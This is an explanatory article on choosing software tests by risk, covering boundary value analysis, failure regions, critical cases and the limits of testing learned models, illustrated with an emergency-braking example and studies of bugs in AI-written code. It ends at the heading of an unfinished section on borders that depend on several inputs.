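# Choosing tests by risk: boundary values, critical cases, and why they reveal less about trained models

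## The problem of choosing which inputs to test

Software testing is the practice of running a program on selected inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Testers have to select because most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases "suitably selected from the usually infinite execution domain". Experienced developers test where they expect a mistake, such as at the last value before a program's behaviour changes, and where a mistake would do serious harm, even if the situation is rare. These habits suit software whose rules somebody has written down. Many systems now also contain models that learned their behaviour from data, and the habits are less well justified for those models.

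An automatic emergency brake can contain both kinds of software. Suppose a car measures its distance from the object ahead and the closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. A braking rule, written in one line of code, is met when the distance is at most 1.5 seconds times the closing speed. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the rule is met at 30 metres or less. The second piece of software is a model trained on labelled pictures, which uses camera images to classify the object as a pedestrian or something else. The car brakes when the rule is met and the model classifies the object as a pedestrian.

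### Why nobody can test everything

The input domain of a program is the set of all inputs it may receive. If the car's computer stores distance and closing speed as 64-bit numbers, each can take 2^64 bit patterns. The braking rule then has 2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that ran a billion billion tests every second would need roughly 11 trillion years to test them all.

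In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It could perform 2^54 different multiplications, each taking some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of them in its working life, but its users still needed every product to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

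ISTQB (2024), a board that sets examinations for software testers, says that testing every input is feasible only in trivial cases. The braking rule becomes a trivial case if the sensors report distances from 0 to 100 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, both in steps of a tenth. That gives 1,001 × 401 = 401,401 pairs, which a laptop can run through in moments. But a brake that smooths out sensor noise by combining the last five pairs of readings has about 10^28 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

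The problem is much worse for a camera. Borg and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Its camera produces pictures of 752 by 480 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only 256 shades of grey, the number of possible pictures would have about 870,000 digits. Nearly all of them would be meaningless speckle, but there are still far too many that show a road to test them all.

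### Faults, failures and failure regions

A fault is a mistake in a program or model, whether or not anyone has seen its effects. A failure is a wrong output on a particular input. ISTQB, which calls a fault a "defect", notes that some faults cause a failure every time the computer executes them, others only in specific circumstances, and some never.

Suppose the brake's programmer types "less than" where the rule requires "at most". At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the program behaves correctly at 29.9 and 30.1 metres but fails at exactly 30.0. The distance equals 1.5 times the speed in 201 of the 401,401 pairs of readings, so about one input in 2,000 fails. If the programmer instead gets the comparison right but types 1.2 in place of 1.5, the car at 20 metres per second doesn't brake until 24 metres, and the program fails at every distance above 24 and up to 30 metres. This range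 of distances widens as the speed rises, and the failing inputs form a wedge covering about 6% of the pairs.

A fault's failure region is the set of inputs on which the fault produces failures. The mistyped comparison's failure region is a thin line, and the mistyped number's is a wedge. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* that several earlier studies independently found that failing inputs cluster, more commonly in blocks or strips than in isolated points. An input's neighbours will therefore probably fail if it fails and succeed if it succeeds. Without some regularity of this kind, a test would give information only about the input tested.

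The word "fault" is imprecise. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that in practice people identify a fault by the change that fixed it, and that many different changes would have worked. One programmer might correct the 1.2 to 1.5. Another might keep the 1.2 and multiply the measured speed by 1.25 first, which has the same effect. They would disagree about which line was at fault but agree about which inputs had failed. Frankl and colleagues therefore define a failure region as the exact set of failing inputs that some change to the program would fix.

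### Partitions, boundaries and oracles

A tester cuts the input domain down to a manageable number of tests by partitioning it into classes whose members the program should treat alike. An obvious partition for the braking rule puts the inputs that call for braking in one class and the remaining inputs in the other. ISTQB reasons that if one member of a class reveals a fault, any other member would reveal it too, so one test per class is enough.

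That holds only if the members of a class all succeed or all fail, a property that Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call homogeneity. The braking class lacks this property in the program with the mistyped 1.2. At 20 metres per second, distances of 10 and 27 metres both belong to the class, but the program passes at 10 and fails at 27. A tester who picked 10 would have missed the fault.

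Testing boundary values is a better way to choose inputs. Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis white paper*, defines the boundary values of a class as its smallest and largest values, which makes sense only where the values have an order. At 20 metres per second, with readings in tenths, the braking class ends at 30.0 metres and the other class begins at 30.1. A single test at 30.0 metres exposes both of the programmer's typing mistakes. Testers check boundary values because, according to the ISTQB syllabus, developers are more likely to make errors there than elsewhere. A collection of street photographs has no natural order, so it has no boundary values in this sense.

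A test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that a human has to make this judgement where nobody has automated it. For the braking rule, the oracle is a multiplication, 1.5 times 20, which shows that the car should brake at 30.0 metres. For the pedestrian detector, it is usually a person who looks at the picture. SMIRK's developers had an easier task because their simulator had placed the pedestrian in the scene and could record which pixels belonged to it.

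### Two reasons for singling out an input

An input may deserve a test because a failure there is more likely or would do more harm. Risk combines the two. The simplest numerical measure of risk, which ISTQB describes, is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

Testing boundary values mainly helps find likely failures. A programmer can easily write "less than" instead of "at most", and in the brake program the consequences of that mistake are modest. If the sensors deliver ten readings a second and one of them is exactly 30.0 metres, the program brakes on the next reading instead, a tenth of a second and 2 metres later.

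A critical case is an input or situation that a tester checks because failure there would do great harm, even if the situation is rare. One example is a child running out from behind a parked van. Most journeys contain no such event, and a tester may have no reason to think that the detector will miss the child, but a miss would be fatal. Hamlet and Taylor, who are otherwise critical of partition testing, defend it for this purpose. Catastrophic failures may be so infrequent that users discover them only when it is too late, and a tester can construct a class of inputs specifically to look for them.

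Judging harm takes some analysis. Borg and colleagues held a workshop on SMIRK's hazards and identified two: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for no good reason. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, though the driver can still step on the brake. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe, but it can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A tester who thought only about pedestrians would have overlooked this second hazard.

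An input can be worth testing both because the system is likely to fail on it and because a failure would do serious harm. SMIRK, for example, has to brake for a pedestrian standing still in the road. Borg and colleagues describe this situation as difficult for some detection systems, and a missed detection could be fatal. But a tester who confuses the two reasons will misjudge the results, because dozens of failures at boundaries may matter less than one failure to brake for a child.

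### Two aims of testing

People also test for different purposes, such as finding faults to remove or estimating how often the finished system will fail. Frankl and colleagues call the first "debug testing" and the second "operational testing". Hamlet and Taylor similarly distinguish seeking failure from seeking confidence, and they expect the two kinds of test to have little in common. Peculiar inputs are good at provoking failures, and for that reason they do not represent normal use.

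Estimating how often a system will fail requires its operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Frankl and colleagues write the profile as Q, which assigns each input t a probability Q(t). The probability θ that the system fails on an input drawn from the profile is the sum of Q(t) over all failing inputs. The probability that it handles N independently drawn inputs without failing is (1 − θ)^N.

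In the earlier example of the brake with the mistyped 1.2, the failure region covers 6% of the possible readings, but drivers do not produce all readings equally often. If one pair of readings in 10,000 from ordinary driving falls inside that region, θ is 0.0001 and the program has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 readings without a failure. A tester who draws readings at random from the profile will need 10,000 tests, on average, to see the first failure. Testing 30.0 metres at 20 metres per second would produce a failure immediately, but the tester could not tell from it whether θ is 0.0001 or 0.1.

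Random testing means drawing inputs by chance from a stated distribution, and it supports an estimate of θ when that distribution is the operational profile. Targeted testing means choosing inputs based on a belief about where failures are likely or harmful, and that belief can be wrong. Frankl and colleagues say that the success of debug testing depends on "whether the tester's assumptions about bugs represent reality", and that even a tester who guesses well may spend time on failures that users would rarely encounter.

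### Coded and learned components

A tester would get correct beliefs about the brake's two parts from different sources. The braking rule is a coded component, which means software whose rules exist as program text that a tester can read, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The pedestrian detector is a learned component, a model whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data.

Developers produce such a model by training, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. They start with a neural network, a very large formula that computes a score for "pedestrian" from the pixel values of a picture. Its millions of adjustable numbers are more or less random at first, so the scores are worthless. A training program goes through thousands of pictures in which the pedestrians are already marked. For each batch, it measures how far the scores are from the right answers, calculates whether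 a small increase in each adjustable number would raise or lower the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After many rounds, the scores agree well with the labels, and the developers freeze the numbers. They then check the model on pictures not used in training.

SMIRK combines the two kinds of component much as the example does. Python code calculates from the radar signal how soon the car would hit the object ahead. If the time is less than four seconds, the code passes the latest camera picture to a trained detector, and further checks follow before the car brakes. Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians to produce training and test data, using eight different figures in 616 scenarios each, and set some of the data aside for an independent test before release. They state their requirements for the detector as percentages.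 For example, it may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so one missed pedestrian does not breach the requirement, whereas one wrong answer at 30.0 metres is enough to show that the example's braking rule is faulty.

Dijkstra thought that testers could not get far with any mechanism if they treated it as a black box, a device they know only by its inputs and outputs. They might miss whole classes of critical inputs, and he saw no hope except in using the mechanism's internal structure. This is easy with the braking rule, because the program text contains the number 1.5, from which anyone can calculate that the behaviour should change at 30 metres. The detector also switches from one answer to another at certain inputs, which form its decision boundary, but a tester can print out every number in the model and still be unable to identify a picture on that boundary.

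Hamlet and Taylor wrote that partition testing "can be no better than the information that defines its subdomains" (the classes into which the inputs are divided). Every targeted test is likewise limited by the information used to choose it, whether the reason is that the input lies on a boundary or that a failure could kill someone. What must a tester know about a system for targeted tests to be useful?

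## Why faults in written code gather at boundaries

A tester of written code needs to know where the program's behaviour is supposed to change and what mistakes programmers tend to make there. Many common mistakes cause wrong results only for inputs next to such a change.

### How one mistake produces a strip of failures

A program sorts its inputs with conditions. The condition "distance is at most 1.5 times closing speed" is true for some pairs of readings and false for others, and the computer runs different instructions in each case. The instructions it runs for an input make up a path, and all inputs that follow the same path form a class. Neighbouring classes meet at a border, which for the braking rule is the line where distance equals 1.5 times closing speed.

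If the programmer gets the condition wrong, the program's border differs from the intended one. The program puts inputs between the two borders in the wrong class and fails on them. Inputs further away fall on the same side of both borders, so the program still handles them correctly. A small mistake therefore tends to produce a narrow strip of failures along the intended border. In the brake example, typing 1.2 moves the border and produces the wedge, while typing "less than" misclassifies only the inputs exactly on the border and produces the thin line.

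The mistake can also be outside the condition. Suppose the speed arrives in kilometres per hour and an earlier line of code divides it by 3.6 to get metres per second. If the programmer types 3.9, the condition is still correct, but a car closing at 72 km/h doesn't brake until about 27.7 metres. Miscounting by one has a similar effect. If the brake should act once the rule has held for three readings in a row, but the code requires four, the program fails only when the count is exactly three.

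Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil observe in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983), that points on or near a border are the most sensitive to errors in it. They also distinguish errors in a border's position from errors in its comparison operator, and a tester must choose points around the border that check for both.

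### Wrong branches, wrong results and missing branches

A domain error occurs when an input follows the wrong path through a program because of a mistake in the conditions. A computation error occurs when the input follows the right path but an instruction on that path calculates the wrong result. White and colleagues credit this distinction to Howden. They designed their tests for domain errors and expected them to catch only some computation errors.

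Tests at a border can all miss a computation error. Suppose the brake's code also calculates how hard to brake. Stopping a car moving at speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/(2d). On the border d is 1.5v, so the formula simplifies to v/3, and a programmer who assumes that braking always starts there might write v/3 into the code. The two formulas agree on the border at every speed. At 20 metres per second and 30.0 metres, for example, both give 6.7 metres per second squared. But if a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car needs a deceleration of 8.0 and brakes at only 6.7, so it takes 30 metres to stop.

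A programmer can also forget a case. Suppose the distance sensor reports 0 when dirt covers it, and the specification requires the car to warn the driver and leave the brakes alone. Without a separate branch for this case, the program treats 0 as a real distance, and the car brakes for any pedestrian in the picture, however far away. Howden called this a missing path error. Tests derived from the program's paths would catch it only by chance, because no condition in the code checks for a reading of 0. A tester who knows the specification and tries both ends of the sensor's range would find it.

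An input in the failure region of a domain error doesn't always expose the error. If the program with the mistyped 1.2 receives a distance of 27 metres while the camera shows a rubbish bin, it takes the wrong branch but still gives the right output, because the car shouldn't brake for a bin. White and colleagues call this coincidental correctness and have to assume that it doesn't happen in their tests.

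### How small real mistakes are

This account works best if programmers' mistakes are small, an assumption researchers call the competent programmer hypothesis. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) describe it as the idea that a program written by a competent programmer who understands the task is either correct or "close" to a correct program.

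Mutation testing is a way of judging a set of tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change such as "less than" for "at most". The tests are good if they detect every mutant that behaves differently from the original. Only an input exactly on the border can expose the "less than" mutant, so the tests must include boundary values to catch it.

Real programs can contain bigger mistakes than a mutant does. To address this, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed the coupling effect, an empirical principle that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple errors will also detect more complex ones. They saw no hope of proving it in general.

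Budd and colleagues did prove a version for decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow from each. They mutated a table by changing a "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". If each rule has a different set of actions, tests that expose all these mutants also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 10 conditions and 8 rules has at most 160 such mutants, so it needs at most 160 tests, compared with 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The proof does not hold when two rules can have the same actions. In their example, eight tests expose every mutant of one table but fail to distinguish it from another table that gives a wrong answer for a combination the tests don't cover.

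Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, measured the size of real mistakes by counting the tokens changed in bug fixes. Tokens are the smallest units of program text, such as a name, a number or an operator. They sampled changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in four programming languages and picked out the bug fixes with a classifier that was right about 79% of the time. A typical fix replaced three or four tokens, whereas most mutation tools change one.

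The mistakes in textbook examples of boundary testing were rare. Among bug fixes confined to one place in the code, adding or removing 1 made up less than 1% of the changes in every language, as did swapping one operator for another. Changes to a constant, such as 1.2 to 1.5, were more common, at 8% to 14%. Gopinath and colleagues also doubt that the coupling effect is enough to support the hypothesis. Tests that catch 90% of all larger changes might still do badly on real faults, because most of those could be among the 10% that are hard to detect.

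These figures show that boundary faults are not mostly one-character slips. Faults may still gather at boundaries, because the number of tokens in a fix is a poor measure of how far the boundary moved. A programmer who replaces "1.2" with "reaction time plus safety margin" changes several tokens to move one boundary. Adding a forgotten check also takes several tokens, and Gopinath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 668 faults in C programs that attributed 64% of them to something missing. The project histories also omit any slip that a programmer corrected before saving the code to the shared project. Researchers have to look at the failing inputs to find out where failures lie.

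### The shapes of failure regions

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, mapped which inputs made two Fortran programs fail. The programs were written for an experiment, and each decided when to shut down a nuclear reactor, following a specification from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. For each of the 30 known faults, Bishop started from a failing input, varied two input variables at a time and plotted which combinations failed. All 30 faults had contiguous failure regions, meaning that the failing inputs lay next to each other. Bishop called the regions "blobs", although many were angular and elongated.

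The shapes of the failure regions depended largely on where in the program the fault lay. Some faults involved only one or two input variables, so their regions were narrow in those directions and extended across the full range in all the others. One fault caused a failure on only about one random input in 10,000, yet its region filled the whole picture in some of Bishop's plots.

Other faults lay in or after a calculation that combined several inputs, such as the one for reactor power. Many combinations of inputs give the same power, and these form a contour, like the line on a map that joins points of equal height. If the program mishandles a range of power values, it fails on a band of inputs between two contours. The brake's wedge is such a band, between the lines where distance divided by closing speed equals 1.2 and 1.5 seconds.

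Later instructions can remove parts of a region. The reactor programs raised an alarm if any of several signals was on, so a faulty signal had no effect when a correct one had already triggered the alarm. Bishop found regions with straight edges where this had happened. A single fault can also produce several separate regions. If the brake's code ignored the direction of steering and mishandled angles around 10 degrees, it would fail around 10 degrees both to the left and to the right.

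Bishop's earlier experiments with the same programs also suggest that failing inputs lie close together. When the inputs drifted in small random steps, as readings from a real plant do, the probability of exactly n successful cycles between two failures fell roughly as n^(−k), with k between 1.2 and 1.8 for the different faults. A program that had just recovered from a failure was therefore much more likely to fail again soon than one that had run for a long time without failing. Clustering would explain this, because just after a failure the readings are still close to the failing inputs. The effect disappeared when the readings were drawn independently at random.

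How often users meet a fault also depends on how the inputs change. A car closing at a steady 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between readings, so every approach that crosses the 6-metre wedge triggers a failure, but only about one approach in 20 produces a reading of exactly 30.0 metres.

Other researchers had seen similar regions. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, noted that faults often cause failures only under special conditions. They therefore proposed running a program several times on slightly different but logically equivalent versions of its input, in the hope that most would fall outside the failure region, and then taking a vote on the results. In later work they mapped failure regions in programs that decide whether to launch a missile. Chen, Kuo and Liu (2008), in *Distributing Test Cases More Evenly in Adaptive Random Testing*, report that Ammann and Knight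 found these regions to be "locally continuous" at the resolution of their scan.

Bishop acknowledges that the reactor application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development, so they may not resemble the faults that remain in finished software. The findings also don't directly show that faults gather at boundaries, because a contiguous region of failures can lie in the middle of a class, as the region of a bad approximation might. Bishop's list of likely causes includes misplaced and missing boundaries, but also wrong table values and insufficient precision. The experiments give good evidence that failures cluster, and the reasoning about conditions explains why many of the clusters should touch a boundary.

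### How many variables a failure needs

Bishop's narrow regions imply that a failure often depends on only a few of a program's inputs. To investigate this, Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails when the power is on "high" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, it takes two conditions to trigger the failure.

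*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) covers the number of conditions needed to trigger software failures. In 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 reports gave enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of these flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. No failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system needed more than six either. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule.

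*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Each condition has a boundary, and the failures lie where both conditions hold, in a corner of the input domain, which is why programmers often call such inputs corner cases. A tester who varied one input at a time, keeping the other at an ordinary value, would have missed the fault.

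The rule greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A program with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10^20 possible combinations. But each test checks one combination of values for each of the 4,845 possible groups of four inputs. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for every group of four.

This only works if the tester picks the right values. The brake's mistyped 1.2 involves just two variables, but a tester who chose distances of 10, 50 and 90 metres and closing speeds of 10, 20 and 30 metres per second could run all nine pairs and see no failure, because none falls inside the wedge. Kuhn and colleagues therefore limit their argument to inputs with a few discrete values, or to inputs that the tester has divided into suitable classes. They add that it may not hold for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events.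 Only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough detail to count, and people are less likely to notice a failure that needs many conditions.

In large systems, many faults come more from how the parts fit together than from any single condition. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, cite two earlier studies in which such interface faults made up 68% and 39% of all faults. Suppose the speed sensor's software reports kilometres per hour while the braking rule expects metres per second. Each part might pass its own boundary tests, but when connected they would make a car closing on a pedestrian at 72 km/h brake at any distance up to 100 metres, because the rule would calculate 1.5 times 72, or 108 metres.

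### Jumps, and programs without them

An engineer who loads a bridge with 20 tonnes learns something about how it will behave under 19, but testing software on one input often gives no such assurance about a nearby one. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that software is hard to make reliable because the mathematical functions describing its behaviour are not continuous. The braking decision, for example, jumps from "don't brake" at 30.1 metres to "brake" at 30.0. A pass at 30.1 is little evidence about 30.0, because the computer follows a different path there and the right answer is the opposite.

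Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, quote Parnas and reply that many everyday programs are continuous. In a continuous program, arbitrarily small changes to the input cause only arbitrarily small changes to the output. A condition in the code doesn't necessarily make the output jump. A program for the absolute value of x returns x when x is positive and −x when it is negative, but the two formulas agree at 0, so the output doesn't jump there. Sorting is continuous too. If every number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1.

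Continuity can depend on which output the tester looks at. When a road in a network gets slightly longer, the length of the shortest route between two towns changes slightly or not at all, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads.

For some continuous programs, passing a test at one input limits the possible error at nearby inputs. Suppose the correct output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, and the program's output by at most L. If the program is exactly right at input x, its error at another input y can't exceed (K + L) × |y − x|. For example, at 20 metres per second, the faulty v/3 formula is exactly right at a distance of 30 metres. Between 25 and 30 metres, the correct deceleration changes by at most 0.32 m/s² per metre, and the program's doesn't change at all. The error at 25 metres therefore can't exceed 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 m/s². The actual error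 is 1.3 m/s², which is still enough to hit the pedestrian. For the decision whether to brake, no value of K exists at the border, because the output changes completely over the smallest possible step in the input.

Chaudhuri and colleagues developed a largely automatic way to prove that a program is continuous, and they expect random tests to cover the behaviour of such a program better. They concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but a tester who knows which parts of a program vary smoothly can still concentrate on the jumps in the rest.

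### Code written by AI

Developers increasingly have AI models write their code. A misplaced boundary causes failures on the inputs next to it, whether a person or a model wrote the code. But models may make each kind of mistake more or less often than people do.

Models make the familiar boundary mistakes when they write code. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) lists boundary-related errors as a separate class, including loops that use "less than" where they need "at most". *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 errors from seven models in four programming languages and repeatedly traces failures to missing boundary checks and weak handling of input. That count includes only programs that failed to compile or crashed, so it leaves out wrong answers. This matters because the same mistake can cause a crash in one language and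 a wrong answer in another. *PROBE* (2026) found that when a number grew too large for its storage, programs in Rust crashed, whereas programs in C, C++ and Java usually carried on with a wrong value.

Omitted cases may be a bigger problem than misplaced boundaries. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) asked models to write small functions from short descriptions. One function had to turn a text such as "2-5" into the list of whole numbers from 2 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code that removed stray spaces and rejected reversed ranges, but the code split the text at the first hyphen. Given "-3-5", it tried to read the empty text before that hyphen as a number and crashed with an obscure message. Every model they tested left omissions of this kind.

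Haeri and Ghelichi picked these tasks because they contain hidden edge cases, so their results don't show how common such omissions are in ordinary work. But they do show that omissions are hard to find without knowing what the program should do. An AI tester that received the specification caught 27 of 30 bugs, while one that planned its tests without the specification caught 2.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases from real projects in which a developer's change to a program introduced a defect that someone later had to repair. In one case, a change to the testing tool Pytest relied on a marker file that one common type of installation doesn't create. The researchers gave eleven models the original task in each case without mentioning the defect. On average, the models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but completed it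 and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both in 24.5%.

Five of the models fixed the defect in 91.2% of cases when they were given a description of it. Asking models in advance to pay attention to edge cases raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.4% to 31.6% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 17.0% to 13.7%.

Patel and colleagues selected cases in which a human developer had already missed the defect, so these numbers suggest that models often overlook the same things people do, not that models are worse than people. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) rated 43.1% of model-written code as less robust than the human reference version, often because it lacked a check on a value or a range. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no higher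 risk of defects in changes written by AI agents than in those written by people, though human review may have helped. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) points out that the studies use different models, prompts and tasks, which makes their results hard to compare.

Some mistakes may be peculiar to models. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites work by Tambon and colleagues that identified ten bug patterns different from those in human code. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), their categories include "hallucinated objects", where a program uses something that doesn't exist, and missing corner cases. Testers therefore have good reason to use boundary tests on AI-written code as well, and to take the cases from the specification, because if the model missed a case, the code will contain no condition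 for it.

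## Deriving boundary tests step by step

A tester can derive boundary tests from a specification by following a fixed procedure. In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman break the procedure into six steps and apply it to a registration form that accepts logins of at least 6 and at most 15 characters.

### From a specification to a list of tests

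The tester first identifies the value domain, the set of values the tested quantity can take. For the length of the login, the domain is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A length of −1 is impossible and needs no test. A length of 0 is possible but invalid, so the program has to reject it. The tester should also check the requirement's wording, since "between 6 and 15" might or might not include 6 and 15, whereas "at least 6 and at most 15" is clear.

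The next step is to partition the possible login lengths. Lengths from 0 to 5 are too short, 6 to 15 are valid, and 16 or more are too long. The boundary values are therefore 0 and 5 for short logins, 6 and 15 for valid ones, and 16 for long ones, which have no maximum length.

The tester then chooses which neighbours of each boundary value to test. Two-value analysis adds the closest value in the adjacent class, so 5 adds 6, and 6 adds 5. Three-value analysis adds the neighbours on both sides, so 5 adds 4 and 6, and 6 adds 5 and 7. After removing duplicates, the tester has five lengths to test with two-value analysis and ten with three-value analysis.

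Finally, the tester writes an actual login for each length and notes the result that the specification requires:

| Length | Login | Expected result | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | too short | both versions |
| 1 | m | too short | three-value only |
| 4 | mari | too short | three-value only |
| 5 | maria | too short | both versions |
| 6 | maria7 | accepted | both versions |
| 7 | maria77 | accepted | three-value only |
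| 14 | maria.gonzalez | accepted | three-value only |
| 15 | maria.gonzalez7 | accepted | both versions |
| 16 | maria.gonzalez77 | too long | both versions |
| 17 | maria.gonzalez777 | too long | three-value only |

Mistakes in the expected results are common enough to matter. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four AI models write 14,320 tests for Java functions. Wrong expected results caused 15.6% of the test failures.

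### Which wrong comparisons the tests catch

A developer can check the minimum length with the condition "length ≤ 5" or "length < 6". Both correctly identify the logins that are too short. There are six comparison operators, so the developer could pick five wrong ones with each number, which makes ten wrong conditions. Hamburg and Roman worked out which of them the tests at 5 and 6 would catch:

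| Condition for "too short" | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 7 | Do 5 and 6 catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| length ≤ 5, length < 6 (correct) | true | true | false | false | |
| length < 5 | true | false | false | false | yes |
| length = 5 | false | true | false | false | **no** |
| length ≠ 5 | true | false | true | true | yes |
| length ≥ 5 | false | true | true | true | yes |
| length > 5 | false | false | true | true | yes |
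| length ≤ 6 | true | true | true | false | yes |
| length = 6 | false | false | true | false | yes |
| length ≠ 6 | true | true | false | true | **no** |
| length ≥ 6 | false | false | true | true | yes |
| length > 6 | false | false | false | true | yes |

A program that passes the tests at 5 and 6 changes its answer from "too short" to "not too short" between those lengths. Eight of the wrong conditions fail at least one of these tests because their answer stays the same or changes in the opposite direction. The conditions "length = 5" and "length ≠ 6" pass both tests, but the first also changes its answer between 4 and 5, and the second between 6 and 7. Three-value analysis catches them with the tests at 4 and 7.

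Hamburg and Roman look at this border by itself. The full set of five two-value tests would catch both mistakes, because "length = 5" doesn't reject an empty login as too short and "length ≠ 6" rejects a login of 15 characters. Both mistakes are more dangerous when a rule has only one border. For example, if a programmer types "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10", two-value tests at 10 and 11 both pass, and it takes a test at 9 to find the mistake.

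Hamburg and Roman suggest using the level of risk to decide whether the extra tests are worth the effort. Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?* describes a more systematic approach from 2024, which treats the choice as an optimisation problem and places a fixed number of tests to maximise the probability of finding a defect.

### Borders where the output does not jump

Boundary tests can reveal a misplaced border only if the output differs on its two sides. Hamburg and Roman give the example of a bank that charges 1% of each trade but at least 1 euro, rounded to the nearest cent. The obvious partition puts amounts up to 100.00 euros in one class, with a fee of 1 euro, and larger amounts in another, with a fee of 1%. Three-value analysis then produces tests at 99.99, 100.00, 100.01 and 100.02 euros. Both formulas give the correct fee of 1.00 euro for all four amounts, so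 the tests can't show which formula the program used.

The remedy is to put the amounts for which the formulas agree in a class of their own:

| Amount in euros | Correct fee | Fee from the wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 99.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 or less |
| 99.50 to 100.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100.50 and above | 1% of the amount | 1.00 |

The useful tests are now at 99.49 and 100.50 euros. Suppose a programmer switches formulas at 101 euros instead of 100. At 100.50 euros, the program charges 1.00 euro instead of the correct 1.01, so the test fails. If the programmer switches at 100.30 euros, the mistake never changes a customer's fee, so no test can find it.

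When a program has several inputs, a poorly chosen boundary test can miss a much bigger mistake. Hierons's *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis* describes a company that sells water and electricity and gives a 20% discount on electricity to customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. If the threshold is 10 units, a tester might choose a customer who buys exactly 10 units of water and no electricity. This input is on the boundary, but there is no electricity to discount, so the bill is the same whether or not the discount applies. The test would pass even if the programmer had set the threshold at 1,000 units.

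This is another case of coincidental correctness, but a tester can predict it. Hierons calls an input "distinguishing" if the formulas for the two neighbouring classes give different results for it, and recommends using only such inputs to check a border. In the example, any customer who buys electricity is a distinguishing input.

Rounding can make even a distinguishing input useless. Suppose a company charges 20 cents per unit of electricity and takes 30% off every unit above a threshold. One hundredth of a unit above the threshold, the discount is worth 0.06 cents, which may disappear when the program rounds the bill. One unit above, it is worth 6 cents. The tester therefore has to choose an input far enough from the threshold for the difference to remain after rounding, but no further, because the test can't detect a threshold that has shifted by less than that distance.

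Programs that are allowed to give different outputs for the same input pose a similar problem. Hierons imagines a shooting game whose target extends from −1 to 1. A shot at position z on the target destroys it with probability (1 − |z|)⁴, and a shot outside never does. To confirm that a position belongs to the target, the tester has to see a hit there, which takes 16 shots on average at −0.5 but 10,000 at −0.9. A hit closer to the border locates it more precisely but takes more shots to get.

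### Borders that depend on several inputs

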